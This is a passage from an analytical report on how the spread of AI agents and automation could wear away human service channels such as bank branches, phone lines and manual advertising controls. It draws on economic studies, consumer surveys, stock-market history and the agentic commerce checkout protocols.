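He also asked corner shop owners in similar towns outside the programme how they thought a terminal would affect their profits. Only 11–16% expected a larger change than the one he had measured. Shops may therefore keep an old arrangement longer than is good for them, then change quickly once enough customers have moved. An insurer could likewise be slow to build an agent interface, then see its rivals build theirs within a year or two.

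Higgins's study provides little evidence on what happens to people who keep to an old channel, because he measured the spread of cards and not whether service got worse for people without one. Shops went on taking cash, and benefit recipients who disliked the card could still withdraw their money from a bank teller. His results show that one group's move to cards can improve what shops offer everyone, but the Swedish surveys are better evidence on whether cash users lose out later.

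### If an AI agent had filled in the form

The four studies capture different parts of the process by which a channel erodes.

| Study | What changed | Main result | Could people still use the old channel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | 3G made mobile banking practical | fewer branches, wider spreads at banks that kept them | yes, at fewer branches and often at a higher price |
| Deshpande and Li | the nearest disability office closed | 10% fewer applications, 16% fewer recipients | yes, at a busier office |
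| Wu and Meyer | remote processing replaced caseworkers | food aid down 15%, cash aid 24%, Medicaid 4% | mostly not, until the state brought back local staff |
| Higgins | a million households received debit cards | other consumers' card adoption up 21% | yes |

Only the banking and Mexican studies test whether one group's move to a new channel changes what institutions offer everyone else, and in both it did. The American disability offices closed mainly because of budgets, technology and population changes, and Indiana removed caseworkers to cut costs and fraud. The disability office and Indiana studies show what people lose when help disappears, but they are not evidence that other people's use of AI agents would make it disappear.

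None of the four involved a tool that could do the task itself. A website replaces the counter but leaves the applicant to work out what the questions mean. An AI agent could ask a disabled person about her treatment in ordinary conversation, complete the form, request her medical records and wait on hold. Local office staff did many of these things. If the people who gave up after a closure had used such an agent, much of the 10% fall might not have happened.

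In Indiana an agent could have tracked renewal dates, kept copies of every document and resent them when the contractor lost them. It would have helped less when a letter didn't say what was wrong, or when an operator had no authority to postpone an interview for someone in hospital. The 24% fall in cash aid is therefore probably too high as a forecast for claimants who have agents, but the studies don't provide a way to estimate by how much.

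Only people who use an agent would benefit from the improvement. People who fill in their own forms would face the same difficulties as before, and the institution might be less likely to notice. Suppose 15% of claimants lose their benefits through paperwork errors. If nine in ten then get agents and their failure rate drops to 1%, the overall rate falls to 2.4%. Officials would see a large improvement, although the rate among people without agents would still be 15%. Indiana abandoned its system after failures too widespread to ignore, and it might not have done so if they had affected only a tenth of claimants.

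Agents could also make human-staffed channels less crowded. If most customers moved to an agent interface first, staff would have more time for each person who still called or visited. This could be a substantial benefit, since in the disability study, where the same number of people had to share fewer offices, crowding accounted for over half of the fall in applications. It requires the institution to keep its staff as demand falls, which the banks that cut branches did not do, and agents not to phone the same line themselves.

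Easier switching might also hold down prices for people who prefer a branch. If a saver let an agent compare interest rates but still did her banking at the counter, her bank would find it harder to overcharge her as long as another bank had a branch nearby.

Jiang and colleagues also simulated a subsidy for older savers who take up mobile banking, and found that it could reduce their disadvantage cost-effectively. In the later of the two drafts, they had instead simulated a limit on the share of branches that banks could close. Banks raised prices to pay for the extra branches, but older savers still gained because they valued branches highly and were less sensitive to price. With AI agents, the equivalent of the subsidy would be to give a free agent, and help setting it up, to people who don't have one. That would suit a claimant who only wants the form done, but someone who wants to complete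 it herself would need something closer to the limit on closures, and other customers would have to bear part of the cost.

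## Surveys and choice experiments on who wants to act in person

The burden of such a limit depends partly on how many people want to deal with an institution themselves. For banking in Britain, the figure depends on the question asked, ranging from the 2% of adults who cannot use a digital service to the 82% who want a counter to be there in case they need it.

### A human on request

Gartner (2026), a research firm that sells advice to heads of customer service, surveyed 3,566 business and private customers in February and March 2026. Of these customers, 87% said it was essential for companies that use generative AI in customer service to offer a way to reach a human. Half said their dealings with companies were easier when the company used generative AI.

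Customers can want a human available and still be willing to use software. Among customers who used generative AI, 58% had used it to complete a task for them, such as booking an appointment or submitting documents. When Gartner asked customers who were unwilling to engage with AI what might change their minds, the most common answer was being able to switch to a human. A staffed line may therefore help a company persuade people to try its software first.

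Respondents can call a human option essential without giving anything up. Gartner would have learned more if it had attached a price to the option, such as £10 a year on the bill, or asked how often people expected to use it. The 87% figure is compatible with only one customer in twenty ringing a staffed line.

People also want to deal with a human for some tasks much more than for others. According to YouGov, 84% of Britons prefer digital self-service for checking a balance and 83% for paying a bill, but they prefer a live employee for complaints, support and complex decisions.

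### Counting the people who want a bank branch

The most quoted British figure comes from the charity Age UK, which campaigns for a legal duty to provide in-person banking. Ipsos polled 1,147 people aged 65 and over in March and April 2022 for the charity's *You can't bank on it anymore* (2023). It asked which of ten activities they would "specifically want to do in person" at a branch or post office, meaning they would not want to do them any other way. Three quarters named at least one. Half named depositing cash, 38% withdrawing it, 28% starting bereavement procedures and 27% opening an account.

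That wording is stricter than most, but the result is partly about cash, which nobody can pay in through a website. The result is also more than four years old, though Wilson repeated it in August 2026 without giving its date. Only 27% of the people polled mainly banked face to face, so at least 48% wanted to do something in person but mainly banked another way.

Surveys of all adults vary more. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British finance, counts 1.2 million adults as digitally excluded, down from 6.9 million in 2017, according to MoneyAge's *One in 10 adults have no cash savings, FCA finds*. The Independent Review of banking access put the number who regularly rely on in-person services at more than three million. The share of adults who use a branch monthly fell from 40% in 2017 to 18%, according to City AM's *One in four Brits cling to bank branches as closures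 soar*. Yet the Post Office's *Research shows nearly half of UK public still use in-person banking monthly* reports that 48% bank in person each month. Age UK's *Access to Banking Services Review* (2026) cites more results from WPI Economics, the consultancy that did the Post Office's research.

| What was counted | Share of UK adults | Source |
|---|---|---|
| digitally excluded | 2% | MoneyAge |
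| regularly rely on in-person banking | over 3 million, or about 5% | Independent Review |
| the same, plus less frequent users | over 4 million, or about 7% | Independent Review |
| visit a branch monthly | 18% | City AM |
| use any in-person banking monthly | 48% | Post Office |
| think there should always be a choice between in-person and digital | 76% | Age UK |
| call future access to at least one in-person service important | 82% | Age UK |

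The Post Office sells counter services to banks and benefits from evidence of demand, but its 48% may also be higher than the FCA's 18% because it covers more than branches. The Post Office's figure for cash use is also higher. Its *Access to Banking Review* says that a quarter of adults use cash for at least half of their transactions, while Wilson gives an FCA figure of 2.6 million people, about one adult in twenty, who used cash for most purchases in 2024.

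HM Treasury's *Access to Banking Services Review Call for Evidence* (2026) acknowledged that some people "desire or prefer" in-person banking but limited the review to those who require it. Age UK objected that many people who usually bank online still need a branch occasionally, for instance after a death in the family. The limit makes the problem small enough to solve with a few shared premises, but it leaves out anyone who could use an app and would rather not, the group this report is most concerned with.

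### Unable or unwilling

How many people fall into each of these groups depends on the question asked. In the Ipsos poll, 31% of people over 65 were uncomfortable with online banking, mainly because they feared fraud, distrusted online banking or lacked computer skills. Only 3% of the uncomfortable group said they simply didn't want to bank online, and Age UK took this as a sign that most could be persuaded. But when Ipsos asked what support would help them bank online, 42% of the same group said they did not want to manage their money online.

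Fear of fraud fits either description. Someone who could learn the app in an afternoon has a reason not to use it if she has read about emptied accounts. Training won't change her mind, but a guarantee that the bank would refund stolen money might.

A larger survey suggests that unwillingness to use AI is much more common than inability. The research company Yonder questioned 5,026 UK adults with a bank account in April 2026 for the FCA's *AI Consumer Research*. Respondents picked up to three main barriers to using AI for their money. The most common was distrust of what it would do with their data, chosen by 59%. Preferring to speak to a human and feeling able to manage without outside help were each chosen by 42%, and a lack of confidence with computers by only 9%. But Yonder used an online panel, so the people least able to use computers had little chance of taking part.

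Some people's inability to use digital services is also hidden because relatives help them. Each year 11 million British adults help somebody else with digital banking, according to research cited by FIMC (2026), a group that works on financial inclusion. If a man's daughter logs in for him, his bank counts him as a digital customer. He already acts through a human agent, and a software agent might give him more privacy. Not everyone wants to talk to a person, either. In the FCA survey, 31% of AI users saw not having to discuss financial difficulties with another person as a benefit of AI.

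### The value of a channel held in reserve

People can value a channel they hardly use. The Riksbank surveyed 2,008 randomly selected people aged 18 to 84 in September 2025. Almost half viewed the decline in cash use as somewhat or very negative, yet seven in ten said their household could manage without cash. Even if everyone in the other three in ten regretted the decline, nearly a fifth of Swedes must regret it without needing cash themselves.

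Those who did say they needed cash wanted it for technical failures, such as an internet outage, and for a crisis or war. The share with a negative view rose from 36% in 2022 to about half in 2023, which the Riksbank thinks may partly reflect Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It was still at that level in 2025, although the share who had paid cash for their last shop purchase had halved. A channel's reserve value, meaning its worth to someone as a fallback, can evidently hold steady while its use falls sharply.

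A provider that counts only use will miss this value. For example, the insurer with 10,000 customers pays £100,000 a year for its telephone line, plus £20 for each customer who uses it. If each customer has a 6% chance each year of a problem that only a call can solve, and being able to call is then worth £200 to her, the line is worth £12 a year to each customer and £120,000 to all of them. With 600 people using it, the line costs £112,000, which is less than the customers gain from it.

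The insurer sees only that 6% of its customers use the line, far below the 17% threshold that would apply even if four in five callers would leave. It could keep the line by charging everyone £11.20 more, but a rival without a line could undercut it by that amount. A customer comparing prices may not think about a call she will probably never make, and an AI agent told to find the cheapest cover would ignore it too.

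In the Ipsos poll, 27% of over-65s visited a bank branch at least monthly, and 21% said they never used face-to-face banking. About half went to a branch less than once a month but at least once a year. A bank that judged demand by its monthly visitors would overlook these occasional users.

A reserve also has to work when many people need it at once. If an outage stopped every customer's agent on the same morning, a telephone line with enough staff for 600 callers a year could not help most of the 10,000 customers. Sweden had a mild example in the summer of 2025, when up to 30% of the cash machines run by Bankomat, the main operator, were out of service at times because the company was taking over its own cash transport.

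### What people would let an AI do with their money

The FCA survey is unusually useful on delegation because it described specific services. Each respondent saw one of five financial tasks and considered three versions of an AI service for it in turn. In the first, the AI only makes recommendations. In the second, it acts but asks permission each time. In the third, it acts alone within rules the customer has set. The table gives the share who said they would definitely or probably use each version if it were available now.

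| Task | Recommends | Acts with permission | Acts alone within set rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managing insurance | 46% | 39% | 24% |
| Switching financial products | 39% | 31% | 21% |
| Borrowing and credit | 35% | 31% | 21% |
| Saving and investing | 34% | 28% | 20% |
| Moving money between accounts | 24% | 21% | 16% |
| All tasks | 36% | 30% | 20% |

Overall, acceptance falls by six percentage points when the AI goes from giving advice to acting with permission, and by another ten when it no longer needs approval case by case. This supports the distinction between carrying out a task and deciding on it. Most people who would accept advice would also let the AI do the work, but many of them want to keep the final say. Wheeler and colleagues' American survey had similar results across a wider range of tasks.

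Across the tasks, 52% of people said they would probably or definitely not use an AI that only makes recommendations, and 68% rejected one that acts alone. Insurance was the most popular use, but an AI that renews, switches or adjusts policies by itself still appealed to only one person in four. More people expected this kind of AI to leave them less knowledgeable about their finances than expected to learn from it.

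Respondents also worried about losing alternatives to AI. From a list of possible harms, 59% were highly concerned that AI would mean they could not discuss their needs with a real person, and 57% that they could lose the ability to make financial decisions unaided. These figures may partly reflect general unease about AI, because between 55% and 68% of respondents were highly concerned about each harm on the list except bias.

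People's behaviour after using AI is better evidence. Of those who had used it when shopping for home insurance, 80% compared its advice with information from providers or other sources, 14% spoke to a real person and only 16% simply followed the suggestion. The home insurance group is small, since 630 people had used AI for any financial product. But the results indicate that early users still rely on pages they can read, and an insurer that replaced those pages with an agent interface would take away their means of checking the advice.

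The survey covered only money. Someone happy to let software renew her car insurance may not want it to handle an asylum claim or an application for a school place, where she can't switch to another provider if something goes wrong.

### Using something only because others do

Even if most people end up using agents, they may not prefer them. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) showed why use and preference can differ in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. They tested whether American college students were using social media platforms that they would rather did not exist.

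In the summer of 2023, experimenters asked students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The main results cover 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users. To encourage honest answers, the experimenters told students that a computer would draw an offer, and that anyone selected would receive it if it was above the lowest payment she had accepted. A student who exaggerated her price would gain nothing and might miss an offer she would have liked.

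Each user considered three situations:

| Situation for four weeks | TikTok users, on average | Instagram users, on average |
|---|---|---|
| She quits alone | want $55 | want $47 |
| She quits, and other participating students are offered money to quit too | want $39 | want $37 |
| All participating students quit, including her | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

In the last situation, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have paid something to switch the platform off for everyone. This is consistent with wanting $55 to quit alone. If a month with no TikTok on campus is worth zero to the average user, a month of using it while others do is worth –$24, and a month of quitting alone is worth –$79. She therefore keeps using TikTok, though she would prefer that nobody did. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap.

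People who did not use TikTok disliked its existence even more, and 83% of them would have paid to have it switched off. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues report in *Product market traps in social media* (2026) that users who wished a platform gone most often said they stayed for fear of missing out. For comparison, the researchers ran the experiment with map and navigation apps. Users valued the existence of these apps highly, and only 5% would have preferred a world without them.

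The result has weaknesses. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused may like the platforms more. Among Instagram users, 39% of those who refused preferred a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who agreed. Students also had to imagine a mass deactivation that would happen only if the researchers recruited two thirds of their university, and those asked about Instagram put the chance of this happening at 45% on average. When asked directly, only 33% of TikTok users preferred a world without TikTok, compared with the 60% who would have paid to switch it off for four weeks. Students may find a month's break with their classmates more appealing than losing the app for good.

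An insurance customer could end up in a similar position. Suppose her insurer cuts its telephone service to two hours a day because most customers use agents. She gives up waiting and gets an agent. The insurer's records now show one more agent user and one less caller, though she would rather everyone had kept telephoning. Her choice shows that she prefers an agent to a two-hour telephone line, but the insurer can't tell from it whether she prefers an agent to the line she used to have.

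The two cases differ in what causes the loss. A student without Instagram misses out because her friends are there, and no company can fix that while they stay. A neighbour's AI agent harms an insurance customer only if the insurer responds by closing its phone line, so the insurer or a law could protect her without anyone giving up an agent. Agents may also be more like maps than TikTok. If they save people money and tedious hours, few will wish agents didn't exist, even among those who miss the telephone. A four-week experiment also doesn't capture a closure, which a customer can't reverse the way a student can reopen her account.

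### Predicting demand once agents are common

Most of the surveys ask people about agents while other channels are still open. In the FCA survey, 56% said they would not use an AI that acts with permission, but they knew they could still log in or telephone. Some would use one if those options disappeared, just as most Ryanair passengers who used paper boarding passes apparently switched to digital ones, so the 56% is not a forecast of how many would keep refusing. A survey would provide better evidence if it asked how much people would pay to use a telephone line that their insurer kept while everyone else used agents.

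Experience could move opinion either way. Among people who had used AI, 40% would let it act with permission, compared with 30% of the whole sample, which implies that fewer than one in ten of those who hadn't used it would. But people who like AI are more likely to have tried it, so the gap doesn't show what would happen if everyone did. Acceptance may also rest partly on a mistaken belief that users could complain formally if something went wrong. When the FCA asked what someone could do if investment advice from a general-purpose tool such as ChatGPT went wrong, 41% of those who used AI for their finances chose a formal complaints route that does not exist. A few well-publicised losses might make them more cautious.

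Age is also an uncertain guide to future demand for human help. Only 14% of people over 75 would let an AI act with permission, compared with 40% of those aged 18 to 24. Today's young adults will probably stay more comfortable with software as they age, but Age UK points out that declining dexterity or cognitive ability can stop people using technology they once managed well. Demand would then shrink but not disappear.

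The ranking of tasks for which people want a human is likely to last longer than any percentage. In the YouGov figures, Britons wanted a live employee for complaints and complex decisions. Older people in the Ipsos poll most often wanted a counter for cash, which software can't hand over, and then for a bereavement or a new account. Agents are likely to take over routine enquiries and payments first. The remaining phone calls would mostly be about a death, a fraud or a disputed claim. Most customers make such calls once in several years, so traffic would look very low even though each call would matter a great deal to the caller.

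Ipsos asked older people what they would do if their bank branch closed, which is the survey question most relevant to the provider's decision. A third said they would bank online, 43% would travel further and 19% would switch to another bank. The 19% is the closest figure in these surveys to a leaving share, and in the earlier example a leaving share of 0.2 was too low to keep a telephone line open at any level of use. The true figure could be higher among people who depend on a branch, since the poll included many who don't, or lower, since people who say they would switch may not do it.

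## Markets where software already places most orders

Investors and advertisers already work in markets where most customers act through software, which people answering surveys about AI agents can only imagine. Most of their software is narrower than an AI agent. A trading program, for example, follows a set strategy and doesn't take on other tasks. Professionals also dominate both markets. But some people in each have continued to make their own decisions, with very different results.

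### From the trading floor to the order book

In 1975, exchanges with manual trading floors dominated the American share market, according to the *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010) from the market's regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Floor traders struck deals face to face. Electronic exchanges replaced these traders with an order book, a list of standing offers to buy or sell at stated prices. A computer matches each new order with the best offer on the list, and if two offers have the same price, the older one trades first.

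Trading in Nasdaq-listed shares moved to computers early, but shares listed on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) traded mainly by hand until October 2006. When a floor trader quoted the best price, a rule restricted other markets from trading at a worse one, even though the trader might take several seconds to honour the quote. This helped protect the floor until 2005, when the SEC withdrew the protection from manual quotes. The NYSE then opened its quotes to fully automated trading.

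The NYSE's share of trading in its listed stocks fell from 79.1% in January 2005 to 25.1% in October 2009. Over the same period, the average time to fill a small order fell from 10.1 seconds to 0.7. The number of trades a day in these stocks, across all markets, rose from 2.9 million in 2005 to 22.1 million in 2009, while the average trade shrank from 724 shares to 268. The SEC attributes the wider change mostly to technology, but the timing suggests that the rule had kept orders going to a slow human channel for longer than customers would have chosen.

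The NYSE floor still operates, but in a much smaller role. When the pandemic closed it on 23 March 2020 (SIFMA, 2020), trading continued electronically.

The percentage of trading now done by algorithms is hard to estimate because it depends on what counts as algorithmic. A pension fund manager may decide to buy a million shares and leave a program to split the purchase into thousands of small orders, so that a person makes the decision but an algorithm places every order. Most market participants use such programs directly or indirectly, according to the SEC, whose staff called algorithms "pervasive" in a 2020 report quoted in Reg Compliance Watch's *SEC Report on Algorithmic Trading*. High-frequency trading, in which firms place orders within tiny fractions of a second, is only one part of algorithmic trading. It has no precise legal definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's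 *High-Frequency Trading* (2014).

### The race for a stale price

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) argues that the order book itself gives firms a reason to spend money on speed. The book handles messages one at a time, so arriving first is valuable even by a few millionths of a second.

Suppose a trading firm acts as a market maker, offering both to buy 1,000 shares of a fund at $99.99 each and to sell 1,000 at $100.01. It profits from the two-cent gap, called the spread. The fund tracks the 500 largest American companies, and so does a futures contract that trades in Chicago. When the Chicago price jumps, each share of the fund is suddenly worth $100.10, and the firm's offer to sell at $100.01 is stale.

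1. The market maker's computer sends a message to cancel the offer.
2. Nine other fast firms have seen the same jump, and their computers send orders to buy at $100.01.
3. The exchange deals with the ten messages in order of arrival. If all the firms are equally fast, the cancellation arrives first one time in ten.
4. The other nine times, a rival buys 1,000 shares for nine cents less than they are worth and makes $90 at the market maker's expense.

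The market maker therefore loses $81 on an average jump. If it trades 10,000 shares with ordinary investors between jumps, it has to earn another 0.81 cents on each share to make up the loss, so it charges those investors a wider spread.

Any of the ten firms can improve its chances by buying a faster connection. Once all ten have bought one, the market maker again wins one race in ten, and every firm has paid for the equipment. A firm that doesn't upgrade loses more races.

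Budish and colleagues propose holding an auction about every tenth of a second instead. All orders that arrive in the same interval would count as simultaneous and trade at a single price. In the example, the market maker would usually have time to cancel. If it didn't, the nine rivals would have to outbid each other, and the price would rise to about $100.10, leaving no bargain to race for.

The race to trade first on the London Stock Exchange earned its winners about 0.5 basis points of all trading, or 5p on every £1,000, according to the Cato Institute, an American think tank. Researchers calculated this from nine weeks of messages in 2015. Ending such races would cut the cost of trading by about 17%, saving £60 million a year in London and perhaps $5 billion worldwide. Those sums are large for the industry, but someone who buys £1,000 of shares twice a year would hardly notice the difference.

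A result from Taiwan is more worrying for people without fast software. Its stock exchange switched from batch auctions to continuous trading in 2020. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, describes a study of the change by Lee and colleagues. The market improved by the usual measures, as shares in small and medium-sized companies became easier to trade and their prices reflected news faster. But the faster traders captured more of the gains, and individual investors in smaller companies lost more.

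Batch auctions also have drawbacks. Aldridge points out that no price can form between auctions, so prices reflect news late, and that most orders in Europe's version take their prices from continuous markets. Even so, *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (2026) reports, using the European regulator's figures, that continuous trading on open order books lost market share in Europe between 2022 and 2025, partly to batch auctions. How much speed matters depends on rules that exchanges and regulators can change.

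### Buying a share by hand

Individual investors can still choose a company and order its shares by hand through a broker's app, without an algorithm of their own. They also lost less than it might seem when the trading floor declined, because they had never been able to trade there themselves. They used to phone a broker, whose colleagues took the order to the floor.

Buying shares has become much cheaper. Until 1997 American exchanges quoted most shares in eighths of a dollar, so the spread was usually at least 12.5 cents. On a $40 share, that is $3.13 for every $1,000 traded. In the London data from 2015, the average spread was just over three basis points, or about 30p for every £1,000. The comparison is rough because the figures cover different countries and different shares, but Aldridge also cites research finding that algorithmic trading narrowed spreads. In 2019 the largest American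 online brokers also stopped charging commission on ordinary share trades, though they earn money from customers in other ways, including payments from the trading firms that fill their orders.

A human investor loses little by being slow if she accepts the current price and means to hold the shares for years. She is more exposed if she leaves an offer standing in the order book, because she is then in a market maker's position without a computer to update her offer quickly. When the price moves elsewhere, fast traders will "pick you off", as Cochrane (2014) puts it, by buying her shares at the price she asked just when they have become worth more.

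A 1993 experiment by Gode and Sunder helps explain why an amateur can get a reasonable deal. They had programs bid at random in a simulated market, with the single restriction that no program could trade at a loss. The programs captured nearly as much of the possible gain from trade as human traders did. Aldridge concludes that this gain depends mostly on a market's rules and rather little on its traders' sophistication. The result concerns the combined gain of all traders, so it doesn't guarantee any one trader a good deal, but it fits the experience of people who buy a few shares by app.

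Some kinds of manual trading became impractical. By the late 2000s high-frequency firms had taken over market making on most exchanges, and a person quoting prices by hand would have been too slow to update them before faster traders took advantage. Ordinary investors also face a risk that average figures leave out. The SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) found that algorithms had improved many measures of market quality in normal conditions, but that some types might make periods of stress worse. High-frequency traders did not start the "flash crash" of May 2010, but they amplified it, and anyone who sold at the market during those minutes could have received a very bad price.

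An individual investor depends on her broker throughout a trade. The broker decides where her order goes, and in September 2009 American brokers filled 17.5% of all share volume without sending it to an outside venue. A broker can also refuse orders. In January 2021 Robinhood, a popular American trading app, stopped its customers from buying more GameStop shares for a day while still letting them sell. Those customers could have opened an account elsewhere, but probably not before the price had moved.

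### How advertisers lost their settings

A florist who advertised on Google fifteen years ago made most of the decisions herself. She chose keywords such as "wedding flowers Leeds", wrote the advertisement and set the most she would pay for a click, perhaps 80p. For each matching search, Google held an instant auction among the advertisers who had chosen those keywords. On Facebook, she picked the town, ages and interests of the people she wanted to reach, and later the places in Meta's apps where the advertisement could appear. No advertiser could judge each auction individually, so she made her decisions through settings, which held only as long as the platform followed them.

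Until 2014, advertisers on Google could insist that their ads compete only for searches that exactly matched their keywords, apart from minor grammatical variants. After that, Google could also enter them in auctions for searches it considered close enough. In the American government's monopoly case against Google, Judge Amit Mehta found that this change brought more bidders into each auction and so raised prices. He also found that Google could do this without losing business because it faced so little competition.

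The government then asked the judge to make Google restore the exact option. He declined in *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025). More than ten years had passed, and many advertisers now used autobidding, in which Google's software sets each bid to pursue a goal such as the most sales for a given budget. A Google executive testified that autobidding largely removed the need for exact matching. According to slides from the U.S. Department of Justice, Google's economic expert said the older practice was becoming "less and less common". The department replies in the slides that matching determines which auctions an advertiser enters, while autobidding determines how much she bids, and that precise matching lets her use her own bids instead of Google's.

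That reply seems right but incomplete. The government called no advertiser at this stage to testify that she still needed the option, and its own marketing expert said only that it "still has a role to play". The judge was also asking whether the option would help competition, a narrower question than whether advertisers want it. Still, advertisers had adapted to losing a control, and Google could then cite this as a reason not to restore it. An insurer might make the same argument to a customer who asked for its telephone line back after ten years of using AI agents.

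#### The position in 2026

Google is now moving older campaigns to AI Max, a set of features that can choose which searches trigger an advertisement, write its text and select the page it leads to. Under the timetable in *We're upgrading Dynamic Search Ads to AI Max* (Ervin, 2026), campaigns that use automatically written text or a campaign-wide broad matching setting will move from September 2026. Dynamic Search Ads, which already build advertisements from the advertiser's website, will follow from February 2027, after advertisers asked for more time.

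All of these campaigns were already partly automated, so the transfer doesn't abolish hand-picked keywords. The default for new campaigns may matter more. According to The Keyword, they start out automated unless the advertiser intervenes, so advertisers who want manual control now have to look for it.

Ervin explains the move by saying that people's searches are becoming more complex and unpredictable, so the software needs broader signs of what they want than the content of an advertiser's web pages. He also reports that advertisers who use all of AI Max get 7% more conversions (sales or other results they want), at a similar cost, than those who use only its search-matching feature. This doesn't show that AI Max beats a campaign run by hand. Advertisers can still set limits on brands and locations and give guidelines for the text. A practitioner writing for Search Engine Land warns that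 campaigns behave "very differently" after the move and advises advertisers to switch early to keep some control over the process.

Meta has gradually reduced advertisers' control over who sees their ads. In 2021 it let advertisers choose to reach people beyond the interests they had selected. By the end of that year, it had permanently switched on this expansion for campaigns aimed at sales and some other goals, according to Loomer, who writes about Meta advertising. In January 2024 Meta extended the feature to every type of campaign. *Expanding the availability of Advantage detailed targeting* (Alston and Jain, 2024), written for Meta, said the feature would go beyond the chosen audience when the system predicted better results. A year later Meta stopped letting advertisers exclude people by interest.

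Advertisers also have less say over where their advertisements appear. From October 2025, a default setting let Meta spend up to 5% of a budget on each place the advertiser had excluded, which PPC Land notes turned an exclusion into a preference. If the florist excluded four places, Meta could spend up to £200 of a £1,000 budget there. EMARKETER's *Meta shifts campaign control from marketers to AI* describes a reported plan to end manual placement selection. In August 2026 a consultant said that some advertisers had already lost this option, though he had not seen this himself and Meta's help pages still described it. PPC Land's *Some Meta advertisers lose placement controls with bid cuts capped at 90%* adds that the suggested substitute can reduce a bid by at most 90%.

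Audience expansion does not override an advertiser's settings for location, age or gender, according to Meta's *Advantage Targeting*, updated in June 2026.

Meta's evidence is that the median cost of a conversion fell by 22.6% when campaigns ran without interest exclusions, a figure it gives in MediaPost's *Meta Further Consolidates Ad-Targeting Options*. Social Media Today reports that most advertisers are moving to broader audiences because they work better, and quotes Loomer calling the need for interest settings "a targeting myth". Loomer has recorded each loss of control and thinks some of the lost controls were useless. Search Engine Land's *Meta expands automated audience targeting options in latest AI push* notes that other advertisers worry the system will waste their money.

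Many advertisers could also have had worse results even though the median improved, and the median reflects only what Meta measures. The florist may not want her funeral wreaths shown next to comedy videos, even if that lowers her cost per sale, and she can no longer rule it out.

### What kept the investor's decision alive

Investors and advertisers both give instructions to software, but only investors can count on the software to follow them. If an investor orders fifty shares in one company, no broker will instead buy her something similar that it expects to do better.

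Share trading differs from advertising partly because a share order is easy to state in full. The shares are identical whoever sells them, and an investor may buy only a few times a year. An advertiser takes part in too many auctions, each too fast, for a person to consider them, so some automation was inevitable. That doesn't explain why the automation had to be Google's or Meta's own, or why it should override a limit the advertiser had set.

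Ownership is probably a more important difference between stock trading and search advertising. In stock trading, the investor's broker, the exchange and the fast trading firms are generally separate companies, and the exchange earns its fee whether a person or a program chose the trade. In search advertising, Google runs the auction, sells the space, supplies the bidding software and reports the results. It also gains when more advertisers enter an auction. Advertisers can hire an independent firm to manage their bids, but that firm relies on Google's data. An executive at Skai, one such firm, testified that Google's reports had become less valuable since Google removed information about rare searches.

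American law requires brokers to seek the best terms reasonably available for a customer's order. It also requires exchanges to file rule changes with the SEC for approval, which makes the changes public. Google had no comparable duties to advertisers. Mehta found that Google had raised prices in steps small enough to pass for the ordinary "noise" of the auctions. He ordered it to disclose material changes from now on, so advertisers should find out when the rules change to their disadvantage, though they still can't stop it.

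Finally, the investor can take her orders to another exchange. In September 2009 no American exchange handled more than 19.4% of share volume, and she could buy the same share on any of them. By contrast, Mehta noted in *United States v. Google LLC* (2025) that only Google and Microsoft supply general search text advertisements in the United States, and in May 2026 Microsoft began testing its own version of AI Max. If the florist left Google, she could no longer advertise to the people who search there. Her leaving share in the earlier cost model is therefore close to zero, so Google risks very little by removing a setting she likes.

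Two markets are too few to show which of these differences was decisive. For a customer who wants to decide for herself, but not necessarily to fill in the forms, they suggest checking whose interests her AI agent must serve and whether several sellers will accept her instructions unchanged. The woman with the home insurance might tell her agent to spend no more than £300 and to include accidental damage. If the agent's company must act in her interest, and several insurers will take the order as she gave it, she is in much the same position as the investor. If the agent belongs to the insurer or to a dominant comparison site, her £300 limit could be treated as a preference, as the florist's exclusions were.

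## Shopping through AI agents: deployments and experiments

An insurer can respect a £300 limit only if the customer's agent has a way to state it. Online shops now have two interfaces for exchanging such information with agents. OpenAI and the payment company Stripe introduced the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) in September 2025. Google and Shopify, which supplies software to online shops, followed with the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) in January 2026.

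### From request to payment

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT for a desk lamp and chooses one from its suggestions. OpenAI's *Agentic Checkout Spec* sets out the rest of an ACP purchase:

1. ChatGPT sends the shop a list of items, with the delivery address if it has one.
2. The shop returns the whole basket as data, including prices, tax, delivery options, the total and any message for the buyer, such as a warning that the lamp is out of stock.
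3. If the buyer picks faster delivery, ChatGPT sends the change and the shop returns a new total.
4. The buyer clicks "Buy" in ChatGPT.
5. ChatGPT sends the payment details, and the shop takes the money through its usual payment company and confirms the order.
6. The shop reports later events, such as dispatch, to ChatGPT.

An agent doesn't need the buyer's card number to start a payment. Sadanani, who works on agent payments at Stripe, writes in *10 things we learned building for the first generation of agentic commerce* that Stripe can issue a token that lets the agent do this with the buyer's permission.

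UCP starts one step earlier, with the agent reading a file in which the shop lists what its system can do. In a demonstration in *Under the Hood* (Handa and Gupta, 2026), an agent learns that a flower shop accepts discount codes, starts an order for a $35 bouquet of roses and gets $3.50 off, all without anyone opening the shop's website.

Normally a person still approves the order. UCP's *Checkout Capability* requires the user to complete the order by hand on a trusted screen, unless the agent and the shop both support signed records called mandates. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) explains that one type of mandate records the user's limits in advance and another ties the user's approval to a final basket and payment. The first type lets the agent buy when the user isn't present. In the British survey of financial tasks, acceptance fell from 30% to 20% at this step.

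| Step | On an ordinary website | Under the protocols |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the item | product pages | a catalogue that software reads |
| Checking the total and delivery | a basket page | data from the shop, which the agent displays |
| Approving | a button on the shop's page | a button in the agent's app, or limits set in advance |
| Paying | a card form | a payment token |
| Anything unusual | the shop's page or staff | often the shop's page |

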